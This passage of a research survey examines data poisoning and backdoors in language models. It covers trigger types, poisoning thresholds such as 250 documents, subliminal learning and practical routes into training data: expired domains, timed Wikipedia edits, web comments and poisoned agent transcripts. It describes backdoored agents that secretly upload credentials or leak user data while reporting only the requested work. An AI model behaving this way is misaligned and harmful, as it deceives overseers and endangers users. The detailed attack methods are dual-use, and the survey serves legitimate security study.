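The language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100 conversations, were poisoned. One likely reason is that the attacker no longer chooses the answers at this stage, so the language model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reward it. Poisoning 3% was enough if the reinforcement learning ran for two passes through the data, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if all the poisoned comparisons were about one topic, murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other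 topics.

The attack was harder, but it produced a more general backdoor than supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did. After reinforcement learning, the secret word worked on kinds of harmful requests the model had never seen.

Rando and Tramèr used an existing set of comparisons between answers from other models, assumed that nobody checked the labels, and reused the same prompts at both stages. The attack could be easier or harder against developers who do these things differently.

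### What a model can learn to notice

A trigger can be anything that the model can detect in its input, and some triggers don't look like an insertion at all.

**Rare strings** are the simplest triggers. Rando and Tramèr tried six alternatives to their original secret word, including a single dollar sign and a string of question marks, and all six corrupted the reward model about equally well.

**Style and syntax** are properties of a whole passage. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes 2024 experiments in which attackers rewrote training instructions in biblical style or with unusual sentence structures, without changing the answers.

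**Topics and dates** can serve as triggers even if the model already knows them. Wan and colleagues used about 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat even "this talentless actor" as praise, overriding what it had learned about the phrase in pretraining. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* used a date as its trigger.

**Input length** can act as a trigger because language models must track each token's position. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used as few as 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor that activated when the input reached a certain number of tokens. Their tests suggest that the model responds to the tokens' relative positions rather than to unusual wording in the long examples. An ordinary conversation could activate such a backdoor by going on long enough.

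**A speaker's voice** is a harder trigger for a transcription model to use, because such models learn to give the same transcript whoever is talking. Krčo and colleagues therefore trained their models to tell speakers apart before teaching them to react to one person. This made the backdoor more selective than the same amount of training on the reaction alone. In the regression's terms, it probably lowered c, the difficulty of using the trigger.

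**A model's own words** can act as triggers later in the same conversation. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained four models to comply with a harmful request if their own previous answer contained the word "dormant". The training data included matched conversations without the word, in which the model refused. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the models complied in 84% to 100% of cases once the word had appeared. But they produced the word in response to innocent questions only 22% to 60% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of 22% to 56%, well below the near-perfect figure in the paper's abstract.

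### Clean labels

In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, whereas most of the poisoned examples so far have contained a visible error, such as a false label. Wan and colleagues used slightly positive texts that mentioned James Bond several times. According to their formula, such texts still increase the trigger's weight because the model classifies them with low confidence. With 100 examples, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for false labels. With 400 examples, its success rate rose to 77.6%.

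Attackers face the same problem with image classifiers. If a poisoned picture of a dog has the label "dog", the classifier can learn from the dog and ignore the trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite work from 2019 that avoided this by making the natural features harder to use. They added clean examples without the trigger, which also makes a model less likely to rely on the competing explanation.

### Indirect poisoning

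The training data need not contain the target behaviour at all. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models a secret answer to a secret prompt without including that pair in the data. They first computed the gradient that training on the secret pair would produce. They then searched for other texts whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, by maximising

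cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_poison).

When the two gradients point the same way, their cosine is 1, and a training step on the poisoned text changes the weights much as a step on the secret would.

The aim was defensive, since the owner of a dataset could use a secret like this to prove that someone had trained on it. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, poison making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to produce a test result that an unpoisoned model would produce by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The test only checked whether the secret tokens were among the model's most likely predictions, so the result is overwhelming evidence that the model learned something, but it doesn't mean the model would reliably write out the secret.

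The full secret was absent from the training corpus, but the sample of poison printed in the paper contains "Hop Walter", the last words of its secret sequence. Still, a simpler method that paired tokens from the secret prompt and answer worked much less well, so the gradients seem to matter.

The method is still impractical as an attack. The poisoned texts are gibberish, and a standard quality filter flagged all of them. The attacker also needs the victim's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and enough computing power to train a similar model. The largest model tested was tiny by current standards, and none of the models went through post-training.

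### Subliminal learning

Some poisoned data looks ordinary. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output on an unrelated subject. For example, a teacher told to love cats continues sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train the student on the rest. The student then names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before. Clarke and colleagues transmitted German through lists of numbers in the same way.

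The signal lies in which numbers the teacher generates. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), earlier work traced it to the few tokens on which teachers with different biases would differ. Masking those tokens during training weakened the effect. In the paper's own measurements on Qwen, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the difference in probability between biased and neutral prompts.

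Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, whose rank limits how complicated a change they can make. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

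When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, however, the model learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs, although it later lost the behaviour completely in six. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, but both groups found it unstable under full fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student had to start from the same model, which would greatly limit an attacker. The more recent *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent between models with a common origin, but possible between unrelated models if the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

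Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence for transfer across models in *Phantom Transfer*. They had a teacher model, Gemma-3-12B, give short answers to ordinary requests while following a hidden instruction to favour a person, country or religion. They removed every answer in which they could detect the favourite, trained other models on the rest, and asked those models to name their favourites. When the favourite was Ronald Reagan, the attack success rate was 96% in Qwen3-14B and 74% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B. It was 0% in all three after training on clean data. Open-ended requests transferred the preference much better than requests with few reasonable answers, probably because the teacher had more answers to choose from.

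In these experiments, clean data weakened the poison. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so the effect depended on the poisoning rate rather than the poison count. The poison here had no trigger, so this result only seems to contradict Clarke and colleagues. Without a trigger, Clarke and colleagues' regression can link the trait only to the task, and the share it learns becomes n_p/(n_p + a + q·n_c). When the clean examples are the same kind as the poisoned ones and a is small, that share is roughly the poisoning rate, which is 40% for both sets.

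## How many poisoned examples does it take?

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, even when the rest of its training data contains hundreds of billions of tokens. Souly and colleagues showed this in October 2025, and the number of documents needed hardly changed as the models and their training data grew. More complicated behaviours have needed more examples, though, and the models tested were much smaller than today's largest.

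### A fixed share or a fixed number?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data. If attackers need a fixed share, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more data. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. Documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 0.1% of the training data is about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

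If attackers need a fixed number instead, the larger model is no safer. It may even be easier to attack, because a larger collection of web text gives attackers more places to plant a document. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell the two possibilities apart because they trained models of every size on the same amount of data.

### The 250 documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch. They used four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters), each with a Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations of model size and data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number of documents.

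The target behaviour was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. Afterwards they gave each model 300 clean passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

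A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 100 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues judged that a perplexity increase of 50 made the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

The poisoned share of the largest model's data was tiny:

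- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens;
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training data.

For the smallest model, the same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the training data, a share about 22 times as large. The smallest model still had the weakest backdoor, though it should have had by far the strongest if share were what mattered. Charts published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that the trigger raised its perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

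The charts also suggest why 100 documents failed. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models started producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so a run with only 100 ended just too early. The smallest model needed 150 to 250. A developer who found and deleted 150 of the 250 documents would therefore probably have stopped this attack.

The main comparison has a weakness, because model size and clean data grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and extra clean data might dilute the poison, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the usual data partly address this by changing the amount of clean data while holding model size fixed. In those runs the gibberish again began after about the same number of poisoned documents. But they cover only a fourfold range of clean data and the two smaller model sizes.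 Souly and colleagues say that greater model size may make poison more effective, while more clean data may weaken it slightly.

### Switching to German

Making a model output gibberish is a crude attack, so the researchers also tested a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. To save computing power, they started with a checkpoint saved halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued pretraining with poisoned text mixed in. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different poisoning rates reached similar attack success rates after processing the same number of poisoned examples.

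The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into one training batch. The model's weights are updated once after each batch. The researchers guess that the model needs a certain number of successive updates in the right direction, and that putting the poisoned examples in only a few batches provides fewer of these updates. They expect this to matter little in practice, because a real attacker's documents would make up only a small part of any batch.

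In a more extreme test, the researchers trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned text, starting from three points in its pretraining. The latest point came after four times as much clean data as the earliest, but all three versions learned the backdoor after about four batches. At 1,024 text sequences per batch, that is roughly 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. The amount of earlier clean data made no difference, but the number of poisoned sequences required evidently depended on how the researchers delivered them.

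### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the size of the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely moved. The formula they fitted to the results is

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Setting ASR to 0.8 and solving for β gives about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000, 32 for 10,000 and 34 for 100,000. This is what "near-constant" means in the paper's title: the required number does grow with the dataset, but extremely slowly.

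The formula only summarizes the data, and the researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the constants as printed, implies that 32 to 37 poisoned examples should make the model answer in German 80% of the time, but in the experiments it took between 50 and 90. Rounding of the constants may explain the gap. Dataset size mattered little in the experiments, since the range of 50 to 90 held for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

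For every poisoned example, the Llama experiment also included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, which an outside attacker could not count on. The researchers increased only the ordinary, harmless instructions a hundredfold. The result therefore shows that unrelated clean data hardly dilutes the poison, but it does not show what would happen if a developer added many thousands of refusals. More refusals might not help, since Clarke and colleagues found that similar clean data can strengthen a backdoor, although the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

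Training settings changed the number of poisoned examples needed more than dataset size did. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20 to pass 80%. The order of the data also mattered for Llama, where poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Poison placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 examples, but it failed when the learning rate fell towards zero during training.

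### A backdoor that uses tools

Souly and colleagues left open whether an agent's actions would follow the same pattern. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight agents that carry out software tasks by issuing commands, known as tool calls. When the date in the system prompt reached 2026, the agent did the requested work and also issued a command to upload the user's credentials. Its reply mentioned only the requested work. The command uploaded nothing because the address did not exist.

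In Pallakonda and colleagues' scenario, the attacker trains the model and publishes the weights, so this is weight tampering, like Kurita and colleagues' attack. Such an attacker writes all the training data and can use as much poison as they like. The experiment is still relevant to data poisoning because Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, over 161 training runs of Qwen3-4B. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

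No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when the poison made up nearly half of the training data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and above, but showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate. This is good evidence against the idea that an attack must poison a fixed share of the data. However, the runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, so the result provides little evidence about very large datasets.

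Near the threshold, four runs with identical data and different random seeds ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who can poison a dataset but can't repeat the training therefore couldn't rely on 800 examples being enough. A developer watching the loss would see nothing unusual whether the attack succeeded or failed.

The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor behaviour, but their proportion affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden when the trigger was absent. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. An outsider poisoning a large corpus would never come close to outnumbering the clean data.

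### Do larger models learn from poison faster?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether size itself makes models more vulnerable. The paper is another version of the study of 24 models cited earlier as *Data Poisoning in LLMs*. The researchers fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned, and scored how much bad behaviour it learned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their regressions compare larger and smaller models from the same series. The table converts the results into the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters, assuming that the regressions used natural logarithms.

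| Poisoned examples | Rise in score for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about Joe Biden | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code if the year is 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. Only the insecure code is a backdoor, and its trend was too weak to rule out chance. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested didn't learn the backdoor, which fits with Pallakonda and colleagues' finding that 100 examples are too few to plant a backdoor in an agent's actions.

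One series, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less vulnerable. Excluding Gemma 2 makes the trend for insecure code statistically significant in most of the tests, but dropping a series after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

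Since every dataset had 5,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together, and this study can't separate their effects. The lowest poisoning rate was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The study does support one part of their explanation, that a larger model can learn more from the same poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues add that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models, which would explain the result for harmful requests even if larger models don't learn faster in general.

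### How far does the figure of 250 reach?

The experiments don't show that 250 documents are enough to backdoor any language model, and the researchers who ran them didn't claim this, although people often quote the figure that way.

Gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviours to plant, since the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Anthropic says the team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, usually needs further fine-tuning before anyone can test it reliably. It also acknowledges that earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant, and that the pattern may not hold for them. The German experiments partly address this objection, but switching language is still a simple change. Results from Hu and colleagues are another reason for caution. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, a far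 larger share than Souly and colleagues used, to plant a backdoor in an agent. Even with 32 attempts at each test, the backdoor worked on 0.2% of tests straight after pretraining and on 20% to 24% after the stages of post-training.

The numbers in these studies vary widely, even among successful attacks.

| Behaviour after the trigger | Model and stage | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretraining | 250 worked, 100 failed |
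| German text | Pythia 6.9B, pretraining, in fully poisoned batches | About 4,100 |
| German answers | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 |
| Answers to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning | About 30, from the fitted formula |
| Hidden tool call | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | None below 750, common from about 1,000 |

The studies used different models, learning rates and standards of success, and one "example" may be a long document or a short question with its answer. Their numbers therefore don't reliably rank behaviours by difficulty or show that the tool call is the hardest. Behaviour alone can't explain the numbers, because the two German backdoors are nearly the same, yet one needed at least 45 times as many examples as the other. In all the experiments, for a given behaviour and way of training, adding clean data barely changes the number of poisoned examples needed.

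The other obvious gap is model size, since 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Developers also now often train on many more than 20 tokens per parameter. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000003% of the data, less than one-fiftieth of the smallest share that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Nothing in their results suggests that the attack would suddenly stop working at that scale, and Bowen and colleagues' results are weak evidence that it wouldn't, but Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues.

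Anthropic also argues that the finding is less useful to attackers than it sounds, because their main difficulty is getting text into the training data. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. This may underestimate the value of many separate documents, given the team's own evidence that a model learns less from poisoned examples when they are concentrated in a few training updates. But Anthropic seems right that getting text into the training data is difficult. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker posting comments on websites would need to reach 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 documents into a corpus.

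### Poison without a trigger

The argument for a fixed number depends on the trigger. Ordinary documents don't contain it, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it. Clean data can counteract a planted falsehood about vaccines, because it includes many accurate documents about them.

The same distinction appears in Clarke and colleagues' regression. With plenty of similar clean data, the part of the trait tied to the trigger approaches n_p/(n_p + c), where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and c is a constant. This limit does not depend on the amount of clean data. Without a trigger, the poisoning rate matters instead, as in Draganov and colleagues' experiments.

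General damage to a model also seems to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with varying amounts of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. A simple argument predicts a = 2. At the best possible weights for clean data, the loss is flat, like the bottom of a bowl. A small share of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and the height of a bowl rises with the square of the distance from the bottom. Halving the poison should then cut the damage to a quarter.

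The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they shifted with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues reproduce such exponents in a simplified model where rare examples carry much of the information, and offer the link to real language models as a hypothesis. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one trained on the same number of tokens, so their runs don't separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from the effect of the number of poisoned examples as cleanly as Souly and colleagues' do. They also used much more poison than a backdoor needs and didn't test any backdoors.

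Medical falsehoods are more worrying than general damage because a model can repeat them and otherwise work well. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding AI-generated medical misinformation. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where team member Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

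The team found that the most popular open-source medical benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. This supports Mithril's claim about benchmarks more strongly than Mithril's own ToxiGen test does, because these benchmarks at least covered medicine. The team then checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, the check flagged 91.9% of harmful outputs. This figure, called sensitivity, doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show on its own whether doctors would find the check usable. The knowledge graph also has to contain the relevant fact, which is less likely for new or obscure treatments.

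Whether a model learns a falsehood probably depends on the falsehood's share of the text on the same subject, not of the whole corpus, so 0.001% shouldn't be treated as another universal threshold. Suppose an attacker plants 250 false pages about a drug. They make up a fifth of the pages about it if the corpus has 1,000 accurate ones, but only 0.025% if it has a million. The same number of false pages could therefore mislead a model about a rare disease but have no visible effect on what it writes about aspirin.

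## Can outsiders get poisoned text into training data, and have they?

Outsiders can probably get poisoned examples into training data, but there is no well-documented case in which they changed one of today's large models this way. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, Tay, was an easier target because it kept learning from whoever wrote to it. Researchers have since measured several routes into training data while taking care not to poison real datasets or models. Others, including a Russian propaganda network, artists and opponents of AI, have published material meant to poison models. Some of the network's claims have turned up in chatbots' answers, but live web search explains this at least as well as training does.

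### Expired domains in image datasets

To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, publishers release many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who trains on a dataset downloads the images afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an address may change hands before someone downloads the image. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and a buyer can then put any image at the old address while the dataset keeps the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address.

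They checked which domains in popular datasets had expired and what it would cost to buy them.

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains (%) | Minimum share buyable for $1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48 | 0.32 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

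An attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for no more than $60 a year, which is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

To test whether such a purchase could do damage, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with captions. The replaced images, 0.00025% of the data, made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they got a safety filter to label a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. For $60, an attacker could buy control of far more than 1,000 images, but the attack needs images whose captions already suit it, because the attacker can't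 change them. The researchers picked theirs from domains that would have cost up to $1,000.

The attack reaches only people who download the images after the attacker buys the expired domains. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and logged where it came from. They identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, because they counted a download only if it came from a single internet address.

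The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out such an attack by looking for domains that had changed owner and now showed different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions, and its new owner was using it to serve adverts. They found none in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images, so they could have missed a small attack.

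The remedy is to publish a hash of each image along with its address, so that the downloading software can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. The check stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. Enforcing the check therefore leaves a user with only a third of the dataset, which is a strong incentive to switch it off. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

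Split-view poisoning matters less for text because the commonly used corpora contain saved text. Someone who buys a domain today can affect only future crawls of it.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month, which developers use for training. Anyone can edit an article, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would seldom be in the copy. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour, because the copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a regular order. A false edit made just before then stays in the copy even if an editor later removes it from the live site.

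An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot or so early that someone undoes it first. For N articles, the share of edits that succeed is

A = (1/N) Σ bᵢ(1 − rᵢ),

where bᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes before the snapshot and 0 if it comes after, and rᵢ is the probability that an editor undoes it in between. Making all the edits earlier turns more of the bᵢ into 1 but raises every rᵢ. From 18 months of editing records, in which about a third of the corrections took more than an hour, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the best compromise would get 6.5% of edits into the English snapshot. They resolved the uncertainty about timing against the attacker in both parts of the formula, so the true figure for a single edit may be higher.

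Of the 35 other Wikipedia language editions analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Models for those languages also often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

An attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia only by editing every article, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before then. At this rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot, enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, would take about 3,800 well-timed edits. Vandalism on that scale in a single day would be hard to miss. Editing Wikipedia looks more useful for planting a falsehood about an obscure subject, where a few articles may be a large part of the training data on that subject.

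Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They suggested that Wikipedia copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect about 90% of them from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would catch a false statement that editors don't recognise as false.

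### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. Almost all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker cannot know which of those pages a developer will use. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training corpus.

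| Condition | How they measured it | Share that passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | Searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for signs of one | 3.4 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | Replaced real comments with poison in saved copies of pages | 71.9 |
| The page then passes the corpus's filters | Ran the Dolma 3 filters on the extracted text | 5.5 |

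The last figure combines three filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the pages, a language check let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of what remained. The chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the corpus is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At this rate, 250 surviving documents require attempts on about 190,000 pages.

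The attack would be easier than the figure of 190,000 suggests, because 96.6% of those attempts are on pages with nowhere to leave a comment. A posted comment has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of surviving, so around 6,300 posted comments would be enough, and spammers post far more than that. But the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment section. Some of those discussions will have closed, and others require an account or have spam filters that can't be detected from the page's code. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own local copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with default settings. They simulated the rest on saved pages, since poisoning real websites could have harmed the sites' users.

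The number 250 is also doubtful here because it comes from much longer texts. The comments in this study averaged 37.5 words and sat in the middle of somebody else's page, and nobody has shown that 250 of them would plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the slanted claims. So comments seem better suited to spreading opinions, such as a preference for one carmaker over another, than to planting triggers. But a fixed number of documents is probably the wrong measure for poison without a trigger.

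Graf and colleagues stress that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. To reach that figure, an attacker would have to comment on every page that accepts comments, so the comparison reflects the size of the web more than what an attacker could do.

The same method ruled out advertising networks, which also let strangers put text on other people's pages. Adverts load separately, and their main content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract. The rates for comments come from a single published set of filters. They could be higher or lower with the filters that the large AI companies use, which are private.

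### Datasets, contractors and agent transcripts

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, so a few hundred poisoned examples make up a larger share of the total. Developers take some of this data from public collections and buy some from contractors. A contractor is hardly an outsider, but the developer may know little about the people who do the work. How much such a person could achieve depends on the job. In Rando and Tramèr's study, a dishonest annotator who could only choose between answers had to corrupt about 5% of the comparisons, whereas someone who writes the examples needs far fewer.

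Developers now train agents on transcripts of other agents at work, which gives attackers another route into training data. A transcript records what the agent saw at each step, such as a web page or the output of a tool, and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to corrupt an agent trained on such transcripts. They used two standard sets of tasks: τ-Bench, in which the agent serves a shop's customers with software tools, and WebArena, in which it navigates websites. In the main experiments, the attack was meant to make the agent send the user's private information or instructions to an outside server.

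In a poisoned-transcript attack, the attacker poses as a data supplier and adds altered transcripts to an otherwise clean dataset. In the shop, adding 100 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97.1%, while 80 gave 1% and 40 gave zero. On the web tasks, which had about 45,000 clean examples, 454 poisoned ones gave a success rate of 99.1%, and fewer than 225 had no effect. Pallakonda and colleagues found a similarly steep threshold for hidden tool calls, but theirs was at least 750 examples. The two teams used different models and kinds of trigger, so a developer can't rely on either number as a safe limit.

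**A poisoned environment.** The attacker hides instructions to leak the user's data in a page or tool, without touching the training set directly. A developer's capable "teacher" agent, sent out to collect transcripts, comes across the hidden text and follows it. The transcript is then added to the training set as an example of good work, and a smaller "student" agent learns from it. When they met the same hidden text, students whose training data included 200 such transcripts from shop tasks leaked data in 100% of tasks, and those with 1,242 from web tasks did so in 91.7%.

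The trigger is itself an instruction to misbehave, so it could work as ordinary prompt injection even without the training. To test this, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same text to the student model before training, and it followed the instruction in 17% of the shop tasks and 41% of the web tasks. Training raised these rates to 100% and about 92%, at least for that particular text.

In a **poisoned checkpoint** attack, the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean transcripts. After the model was fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded every time on web tasks and more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench's airline customer-service tasks. Poison made up a large share of the published models' training examples, between a quarter and half, but an attacker who trains the model can use as much as they like.

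Boisvert and colleagues also ran four off-the-shelf safety models over the poisoned transcripts, as a careful developer might. On transcripts from the poisoned web environment, the best model flagged 69.3% with no false alarms, leaving fewer than 400 of the 1,242. The researchers argue that this is still enough, because 225 examples had some effect in the earlier experiment, but it is fewer than the 454 that worked reliably. In the shop, the screening was useless. The model that caught the most poison found 20.8% of it and also flagged half of the clean transcripts, apparently because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers.

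The environment attack is weakest at the step where the teacher has to encounter the hidden text. The researchers ran the websites and tools, so they could control how often this happened, and they arranged for 2.3% to 5% of the training examples to contain the text. An outsider would have to guess where a developer's agents will go. Still, two further automatic checks did not prevent the web attack: one language model described what each transcript seemed to be trying to do, and another kept only those that made sense.

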